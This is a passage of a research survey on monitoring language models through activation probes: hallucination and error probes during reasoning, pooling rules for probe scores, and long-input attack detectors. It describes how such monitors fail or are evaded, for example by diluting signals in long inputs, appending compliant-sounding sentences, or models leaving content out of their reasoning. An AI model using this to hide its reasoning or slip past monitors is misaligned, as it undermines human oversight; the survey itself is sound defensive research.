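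"Wait" was also more common in reasoning that failed. At the start of a paragraph, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave it an average probability of 15% in correct solutions and 26% in incorrect ones. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, averaging 4% in correct solutions and 2% in incorrect ones. "Wait" probably doesn't cause the errors, since there is more reason to reconsider when a solution is stuck.

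Some of this reconsideration is useless. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 6,023 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Incorrect responses contained twice as many words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however" as correct ones. They also inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that did not contain the word, and the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. In some responses, the model kept checking a correct result until it reached the length limit without giving an answer.

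The three studies reached different results when they suppressed such words:

| Study and model | Suppressed words | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues: reasoning models | Words at the information peaks, such as "So" and "Hmm" | Considerable fall |
| Hwang and colleagues: DeepSeek 32B | Words linked to correct or incorrect solutions | 81.0% to 78.5% |
| Hwang and colleagues: QwQ 32B | Words linked to correct or incorrect solutions | 74.7% to 68.0% |
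| Hwang and colleagues: s1.1 32B | Words linked to correct or incorrect solutions | 70.2% to 70.9% |
| Ding and colleagues: DeepSeek 1.5B | "Wait", "hmm", "but" and similar words | Little change, about 1,000 fewer tokens |

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different words. Ding and colleagues mostly banned words of doubt and contrast, while Qian and colleagues' peaks included words that begin ordinary steps. Response length also matters, because a small model that often runs out of tokens can benefit from writing less. The model s1.1 learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that it copies the words without having learned when they help.

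The evidence from activations is also mixed. Boppana and colleagues counted backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning. These occurred at 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and at 4.5% of steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is therefore too strong. The researchers also found no consistent order between these moments and the shifts. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA, and the pattern changed with the threshold and the time window.

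### Token probability in the reasoning and the answer

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* by Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer using a score called TokenProbe, which is the share of tokens whose log probability is above the average for the response. Despite its name, the score uses no activations or trained classifier. Suppose a model gives four tokens a probability of 0.9 and a fifth 0.1. The score is 80% because the first four tokens are above the average log probability of about −0.54. Halving all five probabilities would leave the score unchanged, so it cannot show that one response is more confident overall than another.

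Across five models and four sets of mathematics problems, the score was 3 to 20% higher in the answer segment than in the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a search followed by a decision. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference. The answer segment mostly restates a result already in the text, so its words are easy to predict whether or not the result is right.

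They also examined four uses of "Wait" in one solution. The two early ones led to useful corrections and had above-average log probability. The two later ones were much less probable than average, and one of them added 700 tokens by reopening a step the model had already confirmed. These examples do not establish low probability as a general sign of useless checking. In the responses where Ding and colleagues counted the most uses of "wait", the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88.

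### Wrong steps and wrong lines of reasoning

A monitor that looks for errors during reasoning must account for both mistakes that affect later steps and mistakes that the model corrects. Suppose the question is which river runs through the capital of Connecticut. The model writes "The capital is New Haven", then "New Haven lies at the mouth of the Quinnipiac". The second sentence is true, but the reasoning would still lead to a wrong answer. If the model then writes "Wait, the capital is Hartford", the reasoning is sound again.

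*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives each sentence two labels to capture this. The step-level label records whether the sentence introduces something wrong or unsupported. The prefix-level label records whether the reasoning up to that point rests on such an error. In the example, the step-level labels are wrong, right, right, and the prefix-level labels are wrong, wrong, right. In the paper's data for Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of steps contained an error, but at 59% of steps the reasoning up to that point rested on one.

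A common way to represent the reasoning so far is to average the activations of all its tokens. If steps are equally long and m_t is the average activation in step t, the overall average z_t changes as follows:

z_t = (1 − 1/t) z_t₋₁ + (1/t) m_t

The second step makes up half of the average when it is added, but the thirtieth makes up only about 3%. Late in the reasoning, the average therefore hardly changes, even when a new step contains a serious error. Lu and colleagues call this saturation. Averaging also gives the first word of a sentence as much weight as the last, although only the last word can attend to the whole sentence.

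Their detector therefore averages only the tokens of the current step. In a step of L tokens, token j gets a weight proportional to exp((j − 1)/(L − 1)), so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Earlier steps can still affect the result because attention has already brought information from them into the current activations.

A second probe estimates whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong, using the current step's representation together with the step-level score. Its training gives extra weight to the final step and adds a penalty:

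L_sync = Σ max(0, s_t − p_t)² s_t²

Here s_t is the step-level score and p_t is the prefix-level score. With a step score of 0.9 and a prefix score of 0.3, the penalty is 0.29. With scores of 0.3 and 0.1, it is only 0.004, so low step scores have little effect. There is no penalty when the prefix score is higher, because an earlier error can still matter when the current step is sound. The prefix score can also fall when the model corrects itself.

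The table compares this method's AUROCs with those from averaging over all earlier tokens. The last two columns show how well each method evaluated the whole chain of thought at its final step.

| Model | Step errors, all earlier tokens | Step errors, current step only | Whole chain, all earlier tokens | Whole chain, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.611 | 0.727 |
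| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.867 | 0.787 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.913 | 0.922 |

The improvement on step errors is consistent with saturation, although the comparison changes both the range of tokens and their weights. Errors later in the reasoning remained harder to detect. For Llama, the AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last third.

In the researchers' examples, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. A monitor with this behaviour would keep raising an alarm after the model had recovered. The labels may contribute to the score's slow fall. Claude 4.5 assigned them with information about whether the final answer was correct, and the researchers removed examples with implausibly sudden recoveries. A live monitor lacks that information and will also encounter any sudden recoveries that occur.

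### Following a score from token to token

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) scored every token of the prompt and reasoning with a probe, and they call the resulting sequence of scores a probe trajectory. In tests on seven reasoning models, they predicted either whether the final response would be harmful or whether a mathematical answer would be wrong.

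A probe that read only the latest token was too erratic to follow because its score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The main alternative kept the largest value seen so far in each dimension of a transformed activation, then calculated the score from these values. This method had an average AUROC of 0.925 for harmful responses, compared with 0.913 for an average over all tokens and 0.720 for the last token alone.

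The good result for the average does not contradict Lu and colleagues. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted one label for the entire response, and a harmful request in the prompt remains relevant until the end. Detecting a new error in step 30, however, requires a representation that changes at step 30. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also observed that the running average reacts less and less as the reasoning gets longer.

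They then trained a second classifier on features of the trajectory, such as its average, its trend and how much it fluctuated. These features raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70, but added little where it already worked well. On unfamiliar datasets, some of the largest gains came from training the second classifier on examples from the new dataset. For Qwen3-32B on one such dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.786 without these examples and to 0.900 with them. In the most important cases for a monitor, where the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, the ordinary probe and the second classifier each caught only about 40% at a false alarm rate of 5%, with no significant difference between them.

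### Solving problems without written reasoning

Newer models can solve hard problems with little or no written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. It reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

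One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. In another test, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

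These results weaken the case for monitors that read the chain of thought, because important steps may never appear in it. They also make activations more valuable as evidence, because a model that solves a problem without writing the steps must still compute the solution in its activations at the prompt and at the tokens it does write.

A simple probe may not be able to read a model's solution at the last prompt token. The computation may take a form that a linear probe cannot use, as GPT-OSS-20B's lower AUROCs at high reasoning effort suggested. The complete answer also may not exist yet at that point. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

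On GPQA, Boppana and colleagues' probes of open models could not predict the answer well at the start because the models still had to work it out in writing. A model that can do more of this work internally may settle on its answer earlier on such questions, as DeepSeek-R1 did on MMLU. A monitor would then have fewer reasoning tokens to read, and probes trained on long written solutions would need new training examples in which the model answers directly. Collecting these examples requires access to the model's activations, which OpenAI controls for GPT-6 Astra.

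## Combining scores from many positions into one alarm

A probe can score every token of a text, but a monitor has to make one decision about the whole text. Pooling combines these scores into one number, which the monitor compares with its threshold. The choice of pooling rule affects what the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Most published comparisons of pooling rules concern harmful requests, broken rules or similar properties, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors for wrong answers.

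### Five pooling rules

Suppose a text has T tokens, h_t is the activation at token t, and s_t = w·h_t is the probe's score there.

| Rule | Pooled score | Works best when the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | Summarised at the end of the text |
| Mean | (1/T) Σ s_t | Spread over most of the text |
| Maximum | max s_t | Strong at a single token |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest value of (s_i + … + s_i₊ₖ₋₁)/k over all starting points i | Concentrated in a passage of about k tokens |
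| Attention | Σ a_t v_t, where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_j) | At tokens that a probe can learn to recognise |

In attention pooling, v_t = u·h_t is the token's score and a_t is its weight. The vectors q and u are learned, and the weights sum to 1. Softmax pooling is simpler. It has no separate q and makes each weight proportional to exp(s_t/φ). The result is close to the mean when φ is large and close to the maximum when φ is small.

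With a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. This equality doesn't generally hold for the maximum, and papers use "max pooling" for two different methods. Some take the highest token score, as in the table. Others take the largest value in each activation dimension across tokens and score the resulting vector, which may combine values from many tokens.

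### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose three tokens in a 200-token response score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The mean is about 0.063, compared with 0.05 if no token stood out. Ordinary variation between responses would probably hide such a small difference. The maximum is 0.9. If the three tokens are next to each other, the maximum of rolling means over ten tokens is about 0.31, while a single stray token at 0.9 would give only 0.14. The rolling mean responds to a short passage but is less sensitive to one odd token than the maximum is. The attention-pooled score depends on the weights, and is about 0.42 if each of the three tokens gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token.

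Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless 500-token response has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To bring this down to 1%, the chance per token would have to be about 0.002%.

The 39% is only an illustration, because the scores of real tokens are correlated. For example, if crossings came in runs of ten, the same rate per token would give a false alarm in about 5% of responses. A builder who uses the maximum score therefore has to set the threshold from the highest scores of whole harmless responses, which should be about as long as those the monitor will score in use.

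### Evidence throughout a text or at its end

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the five rules and softmax pooling on conversations. They call an interaction high-stakes if the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on six other datasets.

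Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them, and the last token did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The last token can attend to all of it, but the model may not store a summary of the stakes there in a form the probe can use. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close to the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, which had only 86 test examples. Specific words may have revealed the stakes in that set.

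Researchers testing hand-written prompts found that attention pooling can also fail when a single word triggers a false alarm or when harmless text dilutes the signal from a harmful request. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Putting a request for a travel itinerary before a request for help with harassment could lower the score.

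In a compliance audit, the order was almost reversed. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could detect rule violations in short texts that each contained a rule and a case. They averaged the results for Llama 3.2 1B over 20 areas of regulation and policy.

| Pooling | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
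| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

These scores are inflated because choosing the best layer raises any probe's score. When the researchers chose the best layer for random directions in the same way, the average AUROC was 0.714 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. In 9 of the 20 areas, the mean over all tokens did no better than a random baseline of this kind.

The mean over all tokens probably performed worse because it included text that didn't help the probe. Deleting the rule left the last-token AUROC at 0.955, so the probe was responding to signs of a violation in the case without using the rule. Including the rule's tokens in the mean would then only dilute those signs.

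Last-token pooling worked well here because the texts ended with the case. When Sadhu and colleagues moved the rule to the end, the AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught before, but adding an opposing sentence at the start made almost no difference. On another benchmark with long transcripts, the last-token probe performed at chance. Most of those transcripts exceeded the researchers' length limit, so the probe read the point where the text was cut off.

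The two studies differ in model, data and training, but *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both patterns in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. On high-stakes conversations, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774 and the best last-token probe 0.687. On sycophancy, a last-token probe had the highest AUROC, 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes had the lowest.

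The form of the replies explains the result for sycophancy. Each reply followed a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and usually only the final word showed whether the model was repeating the user's false belief. Taking the mean across positions diluted the signal from that word with the rest of the template. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it could learn which positions to weight more heavily. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's belief.

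The best rule can change with the topic, even within one study of one kind of text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in sentences. The last token worked best for environmental content, while the maximum in each dimension worked best for social and governance content. The paper suggests that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to summarise, whereas the harder tasks depended on a few strong signals.

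The choice between mean and maximum may matter less for predicting whether an answer is correct if the detector uses only the answer tokens. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicted correctness from how widely the model spread its attention at each answer token. Across two models and three sets of questions, the mean was best or tied for best, the maximum was within about 0.02 AUROC of it, and the minimum was weakest. A short answer has little irrelevant text to dilute the mean and few extra tokens to raise the maximum.

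### Inputs of up to a million tokens

Differences between the rules become extreme in long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts that were mostly code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last part.

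Their attention probes had several heads, each with its own q and u, and added up the results. A variant called MultiMax replaced each head's weighted average with the highest token score. Another took attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest. The researchers also tested an exponential moving average of linear scores:

E_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 E_t₋₁

Each new score makes up half of this average, so older scores fade quickly. The pooled score is the highest value that E_t reaches.

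| Pooling | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, trained with ordinary attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over ten-token attention windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

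The mean missed only 13.7% of short attacks and attention pooling missed 10.0%, so input length caused most of their failures. Attention pooling can dilute a signal too, because even when one token is heavily weighted, all the others still take some of the weight. The three important tokens in the earlier example held 43% of the total weight, but they would hold about 0.02% in a text of 900,000 tokens. According to the paper, the attention probe overtriggers on long inputs, but in its results the probe flagged no harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks.

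The rules based on a maximum caught nearly all the long attacks, but some raised many false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed none of the attacks but flagged 82.1% of harmless long inputs. The ten-token windows gave a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A different threshold would change the percentages in the table.

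Training on long inputs also solved the problem for attention pooling, but at 22 times the training cost. In experiments with another model on public datasets, where the training and test data were alike, ordinary attention pooling was among the best methods and slightly better than MultiMax. Its weakness on long inputs therefore came from being trained on shorter ones.

A monitor can apply two thresholds to the pooled score, clearing texts below the lower one, flagging those above the upper one, and sending the rest to a language model for a closer look. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The high-stakes study also shows the need for a second check. Average AUROCs there were above 0.91, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the best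 probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor.

### Learned weights and the data they need

Attention pooling can do worse than the mean, even though it can in principle imitate the mean by giving every token the same weight. It has to learn its weights from examples, and with few examples it can learn accidental patterns. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean was the strongest rule when training data was scarce, and that attention and softmax pooling needed a minimum amount of data to perform their best. In Bajwa and Poesio's test on high-stakes conversations, attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.755, slightly below the mean's 0.774.

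In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also found that taking the mean across positions worked better than attention pooling. They trained probes on 600 prompts per dataset to predict whether a separate safety model would label a response unsafe. To make a probe work on different models, they replaced each activation with a list of its distances from a shared set of examples. Attention pooling did worse than the mean on these distances but nearly matched it on ordinary activations. Bakker and Louizos attribute part of the gap to the rarity of one of the two labels. If unsafe responses are rare, a probe has few examples to learn which tokens reveal them.

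With more data, learned weights can give a clear advantage. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, detected toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. They measured F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On Llama 3.2 3B, fixed pooling scored 73.5, a simple learned weighting 80.5, and a larger attention network 84.5. The methods ranked in the same order on two other models. But the methods also combined layers differently, and the largest added 35 million parameters, compared with about 3,000 for fixed pooling, so the gain cannot be attributed to the choice of tokens alone.

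A probe may also fail because the builder trains it with one pooling rule and uses it with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and applied them to every token. Taking the maximum score across tokens was worse than reading the last token in every comparison, and the mean did about as well as the last token for sentiment. The paper attributes the loss to using the last token's direction at other positions, and leaves open how well the maximum would do with a direction fitted for it.

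The Gemini results also show that false alarms can rise when a probe is trained with one way of combining scores and used with another. A probe using MultiMax flagged 44.0% of harmless long inputs after training with ordinary attention, but 7.8% after training with the maximum. The mismatch was less harmful for a probe trained on ten-token windows, which flagged 1.9% when the researchers switched it to MultiMax. Hallucination detectors can avoid the mismatch by training on the scores they will use. HaMI trains on the top tenth of tokens, and other detectors train on the highest score in a wrong passage.

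### Pooling a finished response or a growing one

A monitor that checks finished responses can use any of these rules. The rules behave differently in a monitor that might stop the model partway through a response, because it can use only the tokens written so far.

Last-token pooling needs the finished response, because the probe was trained on final tokens and the newest token during generation may be an ordinary word in the middle of a sentence. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that reading the newest token each time also gives an unstable score. HaMI's rule has a related problem, because the number of tokens it selects depends on the length of the whole response. A monitor could repeat the selection after each new token, but the score might then fall as the response grew.

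The maximum is easy to use during generation. The monitor stores the highest score so far, which can never fall, so raising an alarm when a score first crosses the threshold gives the same decision as checking the finished response, but sooner. However, a later correction cannot cancel the alarm. The maximum of rolling means works the same way if the monitor also stores the last k scores, although several suspicious tokens may have to appear before the average crosses the threshold.

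A running mean takes just as little compute, but checking it after every token changes the false alarm rate. Suppose the first token of a harmless response scores 0.9 and the other 199 score 0.05. The running mean starts at 0.9 and ends at about 0.054. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would raise no alarm if it checked only the finished response, but it would raise one at the first token if it checked after every token. The builder has to set the threshold using the highest value that the running mean reaches in harmless responses, or wait for a minimum number of tokens before the first check.

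Attention pooling seems to require new weights for the whole text whenever a token arrives, because all the weights have to add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues show that a monitor can update the result without going back to earlier tokens. Let A_n be the pooled score after n tokens and Z_n the sum of exp(q·h_t) over those tokens. For the next token:

Z_n₊₁ = Z_n + exp(q·h_n₊₁)

β = exp(q·h_n₊₁) / Z_n₊₁

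A_n₊₁ = A_n + β(v_n₊₁ − A_n)

The monitor stores only A and the logarithm of Z for each head, and the logarithm keeps the numbers from becoming too large. It can discard each activation after use, so memory does not grow with the length of the response.

Suppose the pooled score is 0.1, Z is 20, and a new token has a score of 0.9 and an exponential term of 5. Then β is 5/(20 + 5), or 0.2, and the pooled score rises to 0.26. In a longer text where Z is 2,000, the same token raises the pooled score only to 0.102. The update is exact and takes little compute, but the pooled score still responds less to new evidence as the text grows, like the running averages that Lu and colleagues found to saturate. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on complete inputs, so their error rates do not apply to alarms during generation.

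A monitor can also check once, at a fixed point. Bakker and Louizos averaged the activations over the first 128 tokens of solutions to math problems and used them to predict whether the final answers would be right. An ordinary linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.779 over four models, and a probe that used distances from shared examples across all layers reached 0.818. A single check avoids the extra false alarms from repeated checks, but it cannot detect mistakes the model makes after token 128.

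## Hallucination monitors that run while the model writes

A long answer can contain dozens of names, dates and figures, most of them correct. A reader cannot tell from a single score for the whole answer which ones to distrust. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model generates it.

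### Labels for names, dates and citations

Training such a probe requires knowing which tokens are wrong. Many fact-checking systems rewrite a finished response as a list of separate claims and look up each one. A rewritten claim doesn't correspond to particular tokens in the response, and a claim is often complete only at the end of its sentence. Obeso and colleagues therefore label entities: people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity starts and ends at definite tokens, and a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity.

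The researchers collected responses to LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for facts, and to LongFact++, their own set, which is about ten times as large. The new prompts are questions about narrow topics, famous people and court cases, and requests for references, all of which can lead a model to invent details. Claude 4 Sonnet then copied out the entities in each response, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted the last two labels as hallucinations. An entity had to be right in its context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery would not count as supported. The researchers discarded any entity that did not match the response word for word, because Claude occasionally returned text that was not in the response.

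Obeso and colleagues scored their probes on long answers against Claude's labels, so when a probe flags an error that Claude had marked as supported, it counts as a false alarm. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a larger test, the researchers rephrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Errors in real responses may be harder to check than altered Wikipedia facts.

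Some errors have no single wrong entity. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are both real, but the election may never have happened. In such cases, Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase. Half of the labelled passages were about 5 tokens or shorter, and 90% were 13 or shorter.

### The span-maximum loss

The basic probe is linear and reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It gives each token i a probability p_i of belonging to a hallucinated entity. Training minimises

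L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens i in s)

where BCE(y, p) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), a penalty that is small when the score agrees with the label. The first sum covers all tokens. Every token in a hallucinated entity has the label 1, and every other token has the label 0. The weight w_i is 10 inside labelled entities and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities. The second sum covers the entities s and uses only the highest score in each.

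Obeso and colleagues explain the need for the second sum with the phrase "born in 2002", labelled as a hallucination. Suppose the person was born in 2001 and the tokens are "born", "in", "20" and "02". Only "02" is wrong, yet all four tokens have the label 1. Compare a probe that scores them 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 with one that gives all four 0.5:

| Penalty for "born in 2002" | Probe that singles out "02" | Probe that scores every token 0.5 |
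|---|---|---|
| Token by token, before weighting | 7.01 | 2.77 |
| Highest score only | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The token-level sum is lower for the probe that has located nothing, because it penalizes low scores on "born in 20", while the span-maximum sum is lower for the probe that found the error. For a correct entity, the maximum is low only if every token scores low, so the probe cannot reduce its penalty by raising one score in every entity.

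During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from the token-level sum to the maximum over each entity's tokens. Early on, the highest-scoring token in an entity is more or less arbitrary, so the sum trains the probe on all of the entity's tokens. Later, the maximum trains it to concentrate on the most informative one.

A second version of the probe adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to the layers below it. These can make errors easier to detect, but they also change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, unrestricted adapters lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes in the model's next-token probabilities prevented this drop, with accuracy at 71.2%, and barely reduced detection performance. The AUROC on LongFact was 0.890 with the penalty, 0.894 without it, and 0.854 for the linear probe.

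### Detection in long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for Llama 3.3 70B on about 25,000 responses from five models. The table gives AUROCs and the share of errors the adapter probe caught when it flagged 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught by adapter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
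| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The researchers computed semantic entropy in long text by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity. Disagreement among the samples was a poor sign of error, perhaps because a text can often continue correctly in several ways. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination also worked much worse in long text (AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68) than on TriviaQA (0.81 to 0.89).

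The TriviaQA scores benefit from an easy set of questions, since the researchers kept only those that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. On these questions, the smaller Llama's token entropy beat its linear probe, 0.938 to 0.918. MATH has no labelled entities, so the researchers scored each solution by the highest score of any token in it. They had not trained the probes on mathematics, so the probes' success on MATH suggests that they detect more than invented names.

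Probes trained on long text also worked well on short answers. On TriviaQA, a linear probe trained only on LongFact came within 0.05 AUROC of one trained on trivia. On LongFact, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on LongFact, however many trivia examples they had. Trivia answers are much cheaper to label, but they do not replace labelled long text.

### Errors in another model's text

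A probe can also detect hallucinations in text that a different model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe on each of five models and tested each probe on responses from the other four. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on text from the probe's own model.

The reading model has no access to the writer's activations, so its probe can rely only on the text and what the reader learned in training. The reader may have learned the relevant facts, or it may detect the kinds of detail that language models tend to make up, such as page numbers for obscure articles. Larger readers did better on every model's text, and all readers did worse on text from larger writers. This fits the first explanation, because a small model cannot confirm a fact it never learned. The larger readers also had more adapter weights, which may account for some of their advantage. Under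 either explanation, the probe's score assesses the text, so a high score does not mean the writer was uncertain.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a detector built on this principle. An "observer" model reads the source documents, the question and a finished response, and a linear probe on its activations estimates whether the documents support the response. On responses from six models in RAGTruth, observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one of the six models' responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. Asking the same observers directly for a yes/no answer gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, so their activations held information that their answers did not.

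An observer can monitor a model whose activations are unavailable, but this requires running a second model. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for mathematics, with small separate models that score each token of another model's solution.

### What a user would see

Suppose a monitor catches 70% of hallucinated entities and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, roughly as in the table above. Assume also that 5% of entities are hallucinated. Out of 1,000 entities, 50 are hallucinated, and the monitor flags 35 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 35 of its 130 flags, or 27%, are right.

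*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports about 63 checkable entities in an average long answer from Gemma 3 12B. At the assumed rates, a reader would see about eight flags, two on real errors and six on correct details, and one more error would go unflagged. Many readers would soon learn to ignore the flags.

The result depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| Share of entities hallucinated | Share of flags that are right |
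|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 64% |

The 5% error rate is an assumption, but *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports a similar figure for RAGTruth, where 5.6% of tokens are hallucinated. For half the flags to be right at a 5% error rate, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 4% of correct entities while keeping its recall of 70%.

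Rathmayr and colleagues saw this effect in their results. Their probes had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.76 over all six writers, where 35% of responses contained a hallucination. F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two writers that hallucinated in only about 10% of responses. A monitor therefore tends to have a lower F1 score on a model that hallucinates less, even if it ranks that model's errors equally well.

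### Newer detectors and shared benchmarks

A higher AUROC does not guarantee fewer false flags. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) compared the linear probe with a small neural network, training both on Obeso and colleagues' data for Qwen2.5-7B. The neural network raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.902 to 0.953, but raised recall at a 10% false positive rate only from 69% to 70%. The paper's accuracy figures are identical to its AUROCs, which is probably a mistake, so these results need confirming.

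Prasad and colleagues use two probes. The first finds where each entity begins and ends, and the second reads the activations across the entity to estimate whether it is a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues' evaluation took the entity boundaries from the labels, but a live monitor has to detect them. With the boundaries supplied, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. When both probes ran during generation, 85% of the flags were correct and the monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations. That precision was measured on prompts meant to provoke invented details, and it would be lower on text with fewer errors.

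A shared benchmark could show whether the newer methods are better. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, and no type of detector was best in every case. Probes on activations got many of the highest scores, but their scores varied by task. With Llama 3.1 8B, one simple probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on calls to software tools and 0.67 on summaries. The benchmark scores whole responses, so it provides little evidence of how well detectors flag single entities.

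*Enoki* (2026) reports entity-level results on HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. The best system, which uses a 120-billion-parameter model to extract and check facts, had an AUROC of 0.80. Prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors gave 0.78. These systems work on finished text, and the comparison does not show how well a probe running inside the writing model would do.

### Abstention and its cost

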